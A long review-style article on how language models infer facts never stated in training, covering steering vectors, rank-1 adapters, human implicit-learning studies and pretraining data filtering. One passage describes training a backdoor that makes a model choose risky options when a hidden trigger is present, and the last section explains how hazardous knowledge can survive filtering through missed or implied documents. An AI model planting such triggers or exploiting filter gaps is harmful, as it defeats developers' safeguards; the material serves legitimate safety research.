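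To see what the adapters did, the researchers recorded the vectors they added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. They compared every pair of vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 or −1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for vectors at right angles. Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1. An adapter of rank 64 could have added quite different vectors to the two texts, but it added multiples of almost the same vector.

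Researchers can push a model towards a concept or behaviour by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its activations. Wang and colleagues extracted steering vectors from the adapters and used them alone. In the Functions task, these vectors still worked, though less reliably than the adapters. The researchers also trained steering vectors directly. For Locations and Functions, they added the vector only at the code name, which is almost exactly the situation in the small model above. The directly trained vectors did as well as the adapters or better on every task except one, where both failed.

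The researchers could partly read the vector for safe behaviour by checking which words in the model's vocabulary it favoured most. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The top words for the Tokyo vector, such as "URI" and "engender", had no apparent connection to the city.

A researcher can also build a vector without training by taking the model's average activations for "London", subtracting its activations for "City 12345", and adding the difference whenever the code name appears. This works well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to the vector built this way. Training for one function with different random seeds also produced vectors that did not resemble each other much.

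That is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Byrnes's account, in which the code name comes to produce the same state as the real name. The small model suggests one way to reconcile them. After 5,000 documents, v has a length of 75σ, but only 25σ of it lies along the direction for Paris. Its cosine similarity to that direction is therefore 1/3, and two such vectors from separate sets of documents have a similarity of only 1/9. Later layers could respond only to the part that stands for Paris. Alternatively, different vectors may activate the same concept by different routes. The similarities alone don't show which of these happened in Gemma.

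Adapters and steering vectors both failed on a task involving a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the prompt that changes a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one otherwise, then tested whether it could report having a backdoor. It did worse than the original model, although an earlier study had reported better results. Because both methods failed, the experiment does not show whether steering vectors in particular are unable to make a model report this kind of hidden fact.

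But the model did learn the conditional behaviour itself almost perfectly, even when the only change was a constant vector, added whether or not the trigger was present. The researchers suggest that the vector works through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. At each token, a query determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. The added vector could alter the query at the last token so that the model draws on the trigger if there is one. When the researchers restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working.

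### The smallest change that works

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reduced the adapter to rank 1 and put it in a single layer. B then has only one column, so the adapter can only add multiples of one vector. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

They fine-tuned three open models, each on a different habit, and asked the models to describe it. One model learned to take economic risks and another to write insecure code. The third learned to play a game in which it had to get a partner to say "ring" or "spring" without using the word itself. The scores are the share of answers that showed awareness of the habit:

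| | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" game | "Spring" game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, best single layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Rank-32 adapters, every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Directly trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The smallest adapter was enough for the first two habits but not quite enough for the game. To compare habits, the researchers trained copies of the same model on risky choices and on insecure code. The vectors for these two habits, obtained by the same method, were almost exactly at right angles. When they used one habit's vector to test the other habit, only 10% to 22% of the answers showed awareness, so training had not given the models a general ability to observe themselves. Each vector seems to activate one subject, as Byrnes's account would predict. A vector that strengthens the concept of risk might even lead a model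 to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, even if it represents nothing about its own habits.

Training a single vector also works for tasks that don't involve hidden facts. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The vectors produced much of the improvement in reasoning that full fine-tuning does. The one in the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "To" or "Step". So a single vector can change a model's performance a great deal through an effect as simple as changing how its answers begin.

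In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained only the embeddings of these tokens, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the first layer, and left all existing weights unchanged. The models therefore had to process the new tokens with mechanisms from their earlier training, which makes the experiment a fairly direct test of Byrnes's claim that only the first link is missing.

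In one task, the training questions established an order among the new tokens, such as a < b and b < c, and the test asked about pairs that had not appeared, such as a and c. Models trained on the minimum information, with questions only about true statements, failed and learned to accept nearly everything, including b < a. After the researchers added questions about false statements, Llama judged new pairs correctly 61% of the time when they were two links apart and 90% when they were eight or nine links apart. When the researchers instead put the statements in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning, Llama scored below 40%, worse than guessing.

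Llama found distant pairs easier than close ones, as people do when they compare numbers. If it had linked the statements one by one while answering, distant pairs should have been harder, because they take more steps. Training may instead have given each token an approximate position on a scale, so that errors matter less for tokens that are far apart. When the researchers averaged the embeddings over ten runs, the tokens lay in order along a curve, much like Llama's embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 99, but single runs showed no such pattern. A rough scale also fails to explain why Llama answered correctly only 12% of the time when two neighbouring tokens appeared in the wrong order, since it should have given at least 50%.

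The published version, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that the core of the reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers. This agrees with what Treutlein and colleagues inferred from GPT-3.5's failures when the documents were in its prompt. The models still answered inconsistently from one question to the next, and the right answer often became clear only when the researchers asked in several ways.

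### True and false conclusions from one mechanism

If training strengthens whatever link helps prediction, it should also link unrelated things. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalization or Hallucination?* on five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their training data named a city for each of many invented people, but a language for only one in five. No document stated that people in Paris speak French. The models then had to rank ten possible answers for the language of each remaining person.

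With real pairs of cities and languages, the models nearly always ranked the right language first. In other versions the pairings were arbitrary: all the Parisians might speak Japanese, or everyone in one country might use the same programming language. The models learned many of these links too, and Huang and colleagues report that as few as four examples of a link could be enough.

The arbitrary links were weaker, though. The right answer's average rank, where 0 is first place, was between 0.00 and 0.13 for the real pairs and between 0.15 and 4.55 for the arbitrary ones. Ranking the five languages first, in random order, would give an average of 2. Seventeen of the 20 results for arbitrary links were better than that, some only narrowly. Links that match what a model has already learned seem to form more easily, which again fits Byrnes's account.

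Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations, the usual word for a model's confident false statements. In their experiment, these conclusions come from patterns that are present in the training data but are coincidences. If the few Parisians in a training set all happen to program in Java, a model may conclude that the next Parisian does too, in the same way that it concludes she speaks French.

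To explain why training builds such links, the researchers analysed a single-layer network. One table of weights, the value matrix, extracts information from a token, and a second, the output matrix, turns that information into scores for possible answers. Multiplying the two gives one combined table that can express exactly the same things. The researchers trained both versions on data about 80 people in 20 groups of four, which revealed the language of only one person in each group. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate tables could infer the other people's languages.

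A stripped-down example shows the difference. Suppose that Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the data reveal only that Alice speaks French. Each number below is how strongly a person's name raises the score of an answer:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The training data determine three of the numbers but not x. With a combined table, gradient descent, which trains the network through repeated small adjustments, is biased toward the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of squares. Here that sum is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0, so the network learns nothing about Raul's language.

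With separate tables, gradient descent keeps the numbers in the two factors small instead. That amounts to preferring a combined table with a small nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be low for tables that a few repeated patterns can produce. In this example the nuclear norm is

- √((x − 1)² + 4) when x is at most 1;
- 1 + x when x is greater than 1.

It is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 2, compared with 2.24 at x = 0. The network therefore fills the gap with a 1, meaning that Raul speaks French. Both columns are now the same, so the table has rank 1, and a single hidden feature, which we might call "Parisian", can produce all four numbers. No document mentioned this feature. It arose because one shared feature makes the quantity being minimized smaller than separate entries for each person would.

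Huang and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose each group has m people whose language is given in the data and k people whose language isn't. For the facts in the data, training pushes the right answer's score at least 1 above every wrong answer's. For the missing languages, the lead is at least √(m/k), or 1 if that is smaller. If the data give the language of one person in five, the lead is at least 0.5. With a combined table, the right language has no lead over the other languages. The proof applies equally to real and accidental connections, and any m above zero is enough for a lead.

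The result applies to a one-layer network with fixed attention, so it cannot show that the same preference led GPT-3.5 to identify Paris. Full-size language models do keep the two matrices separate, and a LoRA adapter is also a product of two matrices. But Gemma, with such adapters in every layer, still failed on Locations and Functions. A preference for shared features can explain why a model might find the hidden fact, but evidently does not guarantee that it will.

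### Concepts the model does not have

Byrnes's account fits the 2024 tasks well partly because the hidden facts were cities, simple formulas and biased coins, which the models already had words for. Even x + 883 is a new combination of familiar parts. If a concept were not made of familiar parts, the account implies that training would still improve the model's predictions, but the new name would have no existing state to activate. The model should then be unable to state the concept or use it elsewhere.

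None of these experiments tested that directly. Park's experiment with invented Atlantic cities comes closest, because the network could not use the cities in other tasks after training on their distances. But it had no language, so Park could not ask it to state anything. Huang and colleagues' small network learned its links from scratch, but it could only apply them to new people and had no words for the rule.

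A model can represent something new without being able to do much with it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) defined new meanings in the prompt. Open models struggled to use these meanings even when their activations encoded them, and the best closed reasoning models of the time were unreliable too. This is only indirect evidence about training. Fine-tuning may not have the same limit, because it can supply thousands of examples and change how later layers respond.

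### Evidence scattered through ordinary text

Unlike in these experiments, perhaps only one pretraining document in a thousand would bear on a given hidden fact. The small model can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters, but the estimate depends on how the other documents affect the vector v.

If they leave v alone, dilution hardly matters. The model still needs about 5,000 relevant documents, which now lie among 5 million. But suppose that every irrelevant document gives v a random push as large as a relevant one does. With a fraction p of relevant documents among N in total, the shared push is p·N·a and the random part is σ√N. To match the ratio that n undiluted documents give,

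p·N·a / (σ√N) = n·a / (σ√n)

N = n / p²

For n = 5,000 and p = 1/1,000, N is 5 billion documents, and 5 million of them have to be relevant. Interference is probably weakest for a hidden fact with a distinctive name, since training on documents that never mention "City 50337" should do little to change how the model treats it. A fact with no name, like the pair of rules in Mixture of Functions, is more exposed to interference.

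Pretraining also has to create the concepts that facts are about. A hint about Paris cannot strengthen a link to the concept of Paris before the network has formed that concept, so Byrnes's account applies less well to early pretraining. But learning concepts and facts together may have advantages, since Park's network handled the Atlantic cities well when its data included them from the start.

### Inferred concepts built on one another

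Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on the post by Treutlein and colleagues, agreed with Byrnes's interpretation but found it more alarming. Ruthenis was less worried about one new concept made from two familiar ones than about training then using that concept to build another, and so on, up to "a tall tower of implicit patterns" that appear nowhere in the data and grow ever more alien. Overseers would not know what these patterns were, so they could not judge whether they were safe or train them out. Ruthenis was also struck that the model could define the function at all, since the training never required it, and thought this ability had arisen by coincidence.

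Byrnes replied that everyone already knew training finds patterns that help predict text, such as "the vibe of Victorian poetry". He was unsure in what sense such a pattern is absent from the data. A reader of many poems can pick up the vibe even if no poem describes it. He also disagreed that the definition was a coincidence. Turning the idea of x − 176 into words is part of step 3, which a model learns in pretraining because it is useful for many other texts.

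None of the experiments described here tested whether a model can infer one fact from some documents and then use it to make sense of others. The failures that Balesni and colleagues found with pairs of invented facts suggest that this could be hard, but their models had to combine the facts while answering. If Shaki and colleagues are right that the core of the inference happens during training, a model could make a series of inferences during training, each based on earlier ones. Some of these inferences could be false, because the model could also build on an accidental link of the kind Huang and colleagues studied.

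Byrnes's explanation of why models can state what they infer also suggests that Ruthenis's worry is strongest for concepts without names. A model can name City 50337 because training connected the code to a concept that already had a name. A concept several levels up might have no words attached to it, so the model could use it to make predictions without being able to answer questions about it, much as one GPT-3.5 model computed 1.75x fairly well and then wrote down 3.5x.

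## How does this compare with people who learn a rule without being able to state it?

People can also follow rules that they cannot state. Native speakers notice at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, but they often cannot name the rule it breaks. Psychologists call the process behind such abilities implicit learning. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997), a review of three decades of experiments, defines it as learning about the structure of a fairly complex environment, not necessarily on purpose, in a way that leaves the knowledge hard to express.

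Psychologists disagree about whether the learners in these experiments lacked the knowledge they failed to express, or whether the experimenters asked the wrong questions. The same doubt arises when a fine-tuned model predicts a function's outputs but defines the function incorrectly.

### Letter strings and a sugar factory

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published an experiment with strings of letters that looked random but followed an artificial grammar. Such a grammar is like a map of one-way streets, each labelled with a letter. To make a string, the experimenter starts at the entrance, takes a random street at each junction and writes down its letter, until reaching an exit. In one such grammar, XXVJ is valid but XXTJ is not, because no route produces those letters in that order.

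According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Implicit Learning*, participants in Reber's early studies memorized 15 or 20 strings with no mention of rules. Reber then told them that rules existed, without saying what they were, and asked them to sort new strings into valid and invalid ones. They got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. From participants' comments in many later experiments, Reber concluded that they could state some of what they had learned but not all of it.

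Sometimes people can't state any part of a rule they have learned. In *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?*, Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2019) showed 30 people 480 strings each, based on one of two such grammars, and told them after every answer whether it was right. The participants learned to sort the strings better than chance, but none could report any part of the rules.

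In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) studied a different skill. In one task, participants ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to bring its output to a target and keep it there. On each turn, they chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory had produced. Output depended on the previous output as well as the number of workers, so a participant who hit the target by luck could not stay there just by entering the same number again.

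Practice made participants better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining the principles improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked through what they were doing. Talking without the explanation made no difference. When the researchers asked participants how they had reached the target, many left the question blank and protested that they were "unable to put it into words".

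A written questionnaire covers only what its author thought to ask. Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (1989) used a more open test, which Dienes and Berry describe in their review. Learners working on the sugar factory task or a similar one stopped after every ten turns to give complete instructions for doing it. People who had not practised the task then tried to follow a transcript of those instructions. When a learner suddenly improved, the instructions given at that point did not help the followers. Only instructions given about 40 turns later did, so the learners had improved at the task before they could explain how to do it.

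Mathews and colleagues also tried this method on an artificial grammar in 1989. The followers beat chance but always did worse than the learners. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, replaced the followers with a mechanical procedure that applied each learner's stated rules to the test strings. The learners sorted 63% of the strings correctly, but their stated rules sorted only 53%. Chance was 50%, so the rules accounted for 3 of the 13 percentage points by which the learners beat it. Treutlein and colleagues used much the same method in the Functions task when they ran the Python definitions that GPT-3.5 had written.

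### What counts as not knowing?

A failure to explain something is weak evidence of not knowing it. People may be unsure of what they know, or fail to recall it at that moment. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argued that psychologists should call knowledge unconscious only if people fail a test that meets two criteria:

- The information criterion: the test covers the knowledge that actually produces the good performance.
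- The sensitivity criterion: the test can detect all the relevant knowledge that people are conscious of.

The questionnaires about the sugar factory probably failed the information criterion. A participant can control the factory without understanding it, by remembering what worked in each situation. In a later experiment, Marescaux and colleagues asked about specific situations, such as what to do next after employing 400 workers and producing 8,000 tons. Participants answered well when the situation came from their own session and the target was the one they had practised with, but badly when the researchers made up the situation at random. They had learned a list of responses, not a general principle, so a question about principles tested for knowledge they did not have or need.

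Good players were even at a disadvantage on the questionnaire. *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) points out that players who stay on target see fewer different situations than poor players do, so they can answer fewer questions from experience.

For the letter grammars, more sensitive tests revealed knowledge that people's free descriptions had missed. In 1984, Dulany and colleagues had participants mark the part of each string that made it valid or invalid. The marked parts predicted each participant's accuracy almost exactly. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, had people rate isolated pairs of letters, and these ratings could predict how well they sorted whole strings. On this view, Reber's participants consciously knew fragments of the grammar, such as which letters may stand next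 to each other, rather than having absorbed the grammar unconsciously. Knowing these fragments was enough to beat chance. Perruchet and Pacteau also thought it paradoxical that people should learn complex rules without awareness when simple conditioning, in which one event signals another, seems to require it.

Pairs of letters cannot be the whole explanation, though. According to Dienes and Berry, people who had studied whole strings could apply what they had learned to a different set of symbols, while people who had studied only pairs could not. In one study, patients with amnesia sorted new strings almost as well as other people (63% correct against 67%), although they were clearly worse at recognizing strings they had already seen (62% against 72%). Sorting therefore doesn't seem to depend much on consciously remembering the examples.

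Shanks and St. John concluded that no experiment had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning. Dienes and Berry agree that sensitive tests usually reveal the knowledge, but they argue that detecting it this way is the wrong standard for whether it is conscious. Knowledge lies below what they call the objective threshold if people score no better than chance on a direct test of it. It lies below the subjective threshold if they score better than chance without knowing that they have the knowledge. Dienes and Berry think the subjective threshold is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "unconscious", and they describe two ways to test for it.

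The guessing criterion, which comes from research on subliminal perception, uses only the answers that a person calls pure guesses. If more of these are right than chance would predict, the person has knowledge without being aware of it. Suppose someone says they guessed on 100 two-choice questions and gets 60 right. If they were really guessing, they would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, and would get 60 or more only about 3% of the time. In a 1995 experiment by Dienes and others, participants sorted strings well above chance even when they believed they were guessing, and about a third of all answers met this criterion.

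The zero-correlation criterion, introduced by Chan in 1992, uses confidence ratings to test whether people are aware of what they know. If they are, they should be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Chan asked some participants to memorize strings and others to look for rules. The two groups sorted new strings equally well, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 for the memorizers and 0.54 for the rule-seekers. Since the correlation is rarely exactly zero, Dienes and Berry suggest using it to measure how aware people are of their knowledge.

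A sceptic can still object that people who say "I was guessing" often mean "I wasn't very sure". Someone who is 60% confident in each answer and calls them all guesses would meet the guessing criterion even though their knowledge is conscious, but weak.

The dispute later spread to research on how people make decisions. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned the large role that many theories give to such influences and criticized how studies measured awareness. Most of their critics accepted part of this. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but thought Newell and Shanks understated the evidence. They also argued that the mind's organization makes it likely that people know things they cannot report. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*,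 saw no good evidence for an "intelligent" unconscious but warned against ruling out simpler unconscious influences. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcomed some of the methodological advice but rejected the general scepticism. In reply, Shanks and Newell maintained their position in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making* and counted many of the commentators as supporters.

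The critics and the sceptics both accept that people can perform well and still explain poorly how they do it. They disagree about whether a good enough test would always elicit the knowledge missing from those explanations, and about whether knowledge that people mistake for guesswork should count as conscious.

### How knowledge becomes reportable

Many participants in studies of this kind of learning eventually work out what they have been learning. Psychologists often use a reaction-time task in which a target keeps appearing in one of several positions and the participant presses the matching key. The positions follow a repeating sequence, which the experimenters do not mention. People get faster, and they slow down again if the sequence changes. Afterwards, some can recite the sequence, while others say they noticed no pattern.

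Cleeremans and Jiménez propose that each repetition strengthens a person's memory of the sequence, and that the memory becomes conscious once it is strong enough. Under the rival unexpected-event hypothesis, proposed by Frensch and others, people can report the sequence only after they notice something odd about their own performance, such as pressing the right key before the target has appeared. They then look for an explanation and may discover the sequence. In *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021) defend this hypothesis and add that the search produces a new memory, separate from the one that had made the person faster.

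Rünger and Frensch tested the hypothesis in 2008 by switching people back and forth between two sequences. More of these people could report a sequence than in a group that never switched, even though interrupting practice should have made reporting harder if it depended only on how strongly a sequence was learned. The researchers proposed that each switch slowed people down, and that some of them noticed and looked for the cause. In other experiments, people were more likely to discover a sequence if the task allowed them to respond too early. This effect disappeared when they had a simpler explanation for their early responses, such as lapses of attention.

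Schwager, Rünger and colleagues (2012), in *Data-driven sequence learning or search*, compared the two theories more directly. Their participants made 480 responses and then tried to recite the sequence of six positions from the last 180. Anyone who got at least four consecutive positions right counted as able to report it. The three most informative groups were:

| First 300 responses | Last 180 responses | Could report the last sequence |
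|---|---|---|
| Random positions | The tested sequence | 20.3% |
| The tested sequence | The tested sequence | 30.4% |
| A different sequence | The tested sequence | 38.6% |

The first and third groups had practised the tested sequence equally often, so the strength of their memory of it cannot explain why the third did better. The third group also did at least as well as the second, which had practised the tested sequence for more than twice as long, though the difference between them could be due to chance. Some people in the third group had spotted the first sequence early and were probably looking for another. Practising a different sequence beforehand still gave an advantage when these people were left out.

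Other results from the experiment are less favourable to the hypothesis. Schwager and colleagues tried to surprise two further groups by making some targets appear early, but this had no reliable effect. People who practised the sequence but couldn't report it may also have learned too little for a change of sequence to surprise them much, since they sped up no more than people who had mostly seen random positions.

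### Applying the criteria to a language model

These criteria can help show whether a model has knowledge that it fails to put into words and whether it can tell its knowledge from its guesses, but they cannot show whether it is conscious.

Under the information criterion, a model's failure to define a function doesn't prove that it learned a rule it can't state. If GPT-3.5 had only memorized the inputs and outputs in the Functions task, as the factory players memorized situations, it would have had no rule to report.

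Treutlein's correlation of about 0.16 between models' scores for computing a function and for defining it partly avoids this problem, because he tested the computing on inputs outside the training range. A memorized table has no outputs for those inputs, so a model that gets them right must have learned something more general. With a correlation this low, differences in one score account for less than 3% of the variation in the other. A model's ability to extend a function to new inputs is therefore a poor predictor of whether it can define the function.

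The low correlation does not show that the models had a precise rule and were unable to express it. Errors outside the training range may have other causes, and Treutlein's impression from the plots was that many looked like noise or faulty arithmetic rather than a wrong formula. Noise in either score also lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

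Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of each score's variation that is not noise. If both were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.32 would appear as 0.16. Nobody has published the reliabilities, but Treutlein and colleagues warn that results for single functions are noisy. The correlation would also be low if the models computed nearly all the functions well, because their scores for computing them would then vary little.

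The definitions look much like the fragments that sceptics found in human learners. Treutlein posted 21 of one model's answers when asked to define 1.75x. Nine were blank or just the label that Python prints for a function, and one was the number 2.25. The other 11 were formulas that multiplied x by a constant, though never by 1.75. Many of the functions in the training data did something else, such as adding a number or taking a remainder. So the model could report what kind of function it was, just as Perruchet and Pacteau's participants could report pairs of letters without knowing the whole grammar. A score that counts only exact definitions does not measure this partial knowledge.

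More sensitive tests also showed that the models had some knowledge in the other tasks. In Mixture of Functions, the models were poor at picking out the two functions but still beat the baseline, so their knowledge was above what Dienes and Berry call the objective threshold. The Coins task is harder to classify, because the researchers could identify the exact bias only by comparing answers from several models.

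Treutlein's correlation also differs from Chan's, which compared people's confidence with their accuracy on the same answers to find out whether they knew when they were right. Treutlein compared two kinds of performance, which is closer to what Berry and Broadbent did with factory control and written questions. To apply Chan's criterion to a model, a researcher would ask how confident it is in each answer and check whether its confidence is higher when it is right. For the guessing criterion, the researcher would look only at the answers the model calls guesses. A model could name City 50337 correctly and still fail both tests if it were no more confident in "Paris" than in its wrong answers about other cities.

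The successful models resemble people with explicit knowledge in that they can apply what they learned to a different task. Dienes and Berry argue that implicit knowledge transfers poorly to related tasks. For example, people who had learned to control one simulated system did no better on a second one that followed the same equation but had a different cover story. GPT-3.5, by contrast, learned about City 50337 from distances and directions and could then answer questions about its food.

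### Artificial languages in a prompt

Ma and Xu (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, adapting three experiments on human language learning for GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models. They put the examples in the prompt, tested the models and then asked them about the patterns. This is in-context learning, so the results are not evidence about facts learned in training. The examples also stayed in the prompt when the models were asked for the rule, whereas human participants have to answer from memory.

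In the first experiment, the models read short paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Some nouns formed their plural with the regular ending "-ka", and each of the others had a different ending. The models then had to form the plurals of six new nouns. Ma and Xu ran each version 15 times per model and afterwards asked how the model had chosen its answers:

| | Used "-ka" for new nouns | Runs that identified "-ka" as the regular ending |
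|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five regular nouns | 75.6% | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini, three regular nouns | 56.7% | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o, five regular nouns | 41.7% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4o, three regular nouns | 5.0% | 0 of 15 |

Human adults used "-ka" 65% of the time with five regular nouns and 51.7% with three, so o3-mini was closer to the adults. With three regular nouns, the o3-mini runs that identified the ending also tended to use it more (correlation of 0.66).

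GPT-4o's results with five regular nouns look like implicit learning: it used the regular ending in two answers out of five but never identified it correctly. But in some runs it named both "-ka" and "-po" as regular, which is partly right. Ma and Xu's scoring may have missed some of what it had learned, as happened with the human learners when experimenters relied on free descriptions. The 15 runs also aren't equivalent to 15 people, because they used only three orderings of the paragraphs, with five runs each, and Ma and Xu set GPT-4o to give its most probable answer every time, which makes repeated runs very similar.

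The second experiment used a small language in which short marker words had to come before certain other words. After 24 example sentences, the models judged 96 new ones. Human participants quickly learned the word order but had trouble learning which marker went with which words. GPT-4o never accepted an ungrammatical sentence, but it rejected about 40% of the grammatical ones. When Ma and Xu questioned it, its answers correctly distinguished markers from other words and gave part of the word order, but not which markers went with which words. O3-mini rejected nearly every sentence. In many runs, its stated reason was that it had accepted only sentences that matched an example, which fits its judgments.

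In their third experiment, Ma and Xu used the two grammars on which none of Alamia and colleagues' participants could report any rules. Both models improved with feedback over 120 strings and, like people, did better on one grammar than the other. They also answered questions about that grammar's rules more accurately than about the other's. These results don't show that the models were better than people at stating rules, because the people chose from multiple-choice answers and the models wrote their own.

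Ma and Xu call all of this implicit learning, but the term fits o3-mini badly. OpenAI trained that model to reason before it answers, so it could have formed and tested explicit hypotheses about the examples in its prompt. That would make it more like Chan's rule-seekers than the memorizers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A person in one of these experiments can notice that the task is getting easier, wonder why, guess at a pattern and check the guess on the next few trials. A model in the fine-tuning experiments had no such opportunity, because it processed each document separately and wrote nothing down between them. Its prediction errors drove the learning, as surprise does in the unexpected-event hypothesis, but they changed the weights directly and did not start a search for an explanation. The researchers also could not have told the model to look for rules while it trained,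 as Chan told some participants to do.

GPT-3.5 nevertheless identified the hidden cities more often than not. If Frensch and others are right that people need a conscious search before they can report a sequence, models can become able to report a fact in another way. The strength theory looks closer to how fine-tuning works, where many small changes can add up to something like a steering vector that activates a familiar concept. But strength cannot be all that matters for models either, since some predicted a function's outputs well but could not define it.

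The two kinds of learner also differ in what they have to put into words. Reber's participants would have had to describe an unfamiliar network of junctions and letters that has no ordinary name, whereas GPT-3.5 only had to say "Paris" or write a kind of formula that had appeared many times in its pretraining data. The human experiments are therefore a better guide to how models might handle concepts that have no name. Fine-tuning a model on strings from one of Reber's grammars and then asking it to state the rules would be a closer comparison.

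Finally, models learn to describe their own behaviour from text written by people, which includes many accounts of how someone solved a puzzle, followed a hunch or guessed. In one of Ma and Xu's runs, o3-mini wrote that its judgements rested on "an overall impression" rather than explicit rules, much as a human participant might. The model may have been describing how it reached its answers, or it may have produced the kind of sentence people write when they can't explain theirs. The second is more likely, because a learner with a good overall impression of the language should have accepted many of the grammatical sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly all of them.

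## Does removing a fact from the training data keep a model from learning it?

Developers who don't want a model to know something can remove the text about it before pretraining, which is called data filtering. In the studies so far, filtering works well against knowledge that documents state outright. But most of these studies weren't designed to test whether a model could infer the missing facts from the remaining text, as GPT-3.5 did with the identity of City 50337.

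### How a filter works

A pretraining collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. Developers therefore run a cheap test on everything and a better one only on what the cheap test flags. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter for biology that might help someone make a weapon. It has three steps:

1. A program compares each document with a list of terms that are typical of hazardous texts. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms stay in the collection.
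2. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to be hazardous.
3. The program removes every document whose estimate is above a chosen threshold.

EleutherAI, which led the project, reports in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post that the list has about 6,000 terms and the collection over 400 million documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed the first step. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

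Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more of the hazardous documents, but also more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

### Three ways for knowledge to survive

Even after filtering, a model may get hold of the unwanted knowledge in three ways:

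- **Missed statements.** The filter overlooks some documents that state the fact.
- **Implied evidence.** Harmless documents each contain a hint of the fact, and the model combines them.
- **Later supply.** A user or a search tool puts the fact into the prompt after training.

Suppose 1,000 documents state a fact and the filter catches 99% of them. The remaining ten might be just enough for a model to learn it from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and other text, and assumed that a model needs to see the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, together at least ten times to have a fair chance of learning it. A filter that caught 99.9% would leave one. But a collection ten times as large might have 10,000 such documents, and the 99% filter would then leave 100.

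Suppose that another 5,000 documents only imply the fact, like those about City 50337. The 99% figure doesn't apply to them, because they don't contain what the filter looks for. If the filter removes 8% of them by accident, 4,600 remain. In the simplified model of training described earlier, 5,000 documents push a model 22 times as far towards "Paris" as in a typical unrelated direction. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of documents, so with 4,600 it is still about 21. To bring it down to 1, the filter would have to remove 99.8% of these documents, leaving only ten.

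This example is too pessimistic in one respect. Real filters remove text about a whole subject, and the harmless documents they remove by mistake are often about closely related matters, so they are also the most likely to contain hints. A filter that wrongly removes many harmless documents may therefore protect better against inference than a precise one, though the model would also learn less about other things.

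### Filtering hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The final stage of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, included extra scientific and instructional text. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage, where it cleared about half of the flagged documents, so only 4.96% were removed.

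To test the models, the researchers used multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained the unfiltered model until it answered about 50% correctly, where guessing gives 25%. But always picking the longest answer would give 46%, so they made two harder versions of the test. The first kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. In the second, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model on the first version and no better than chance on the second. Filtering hardly changed their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

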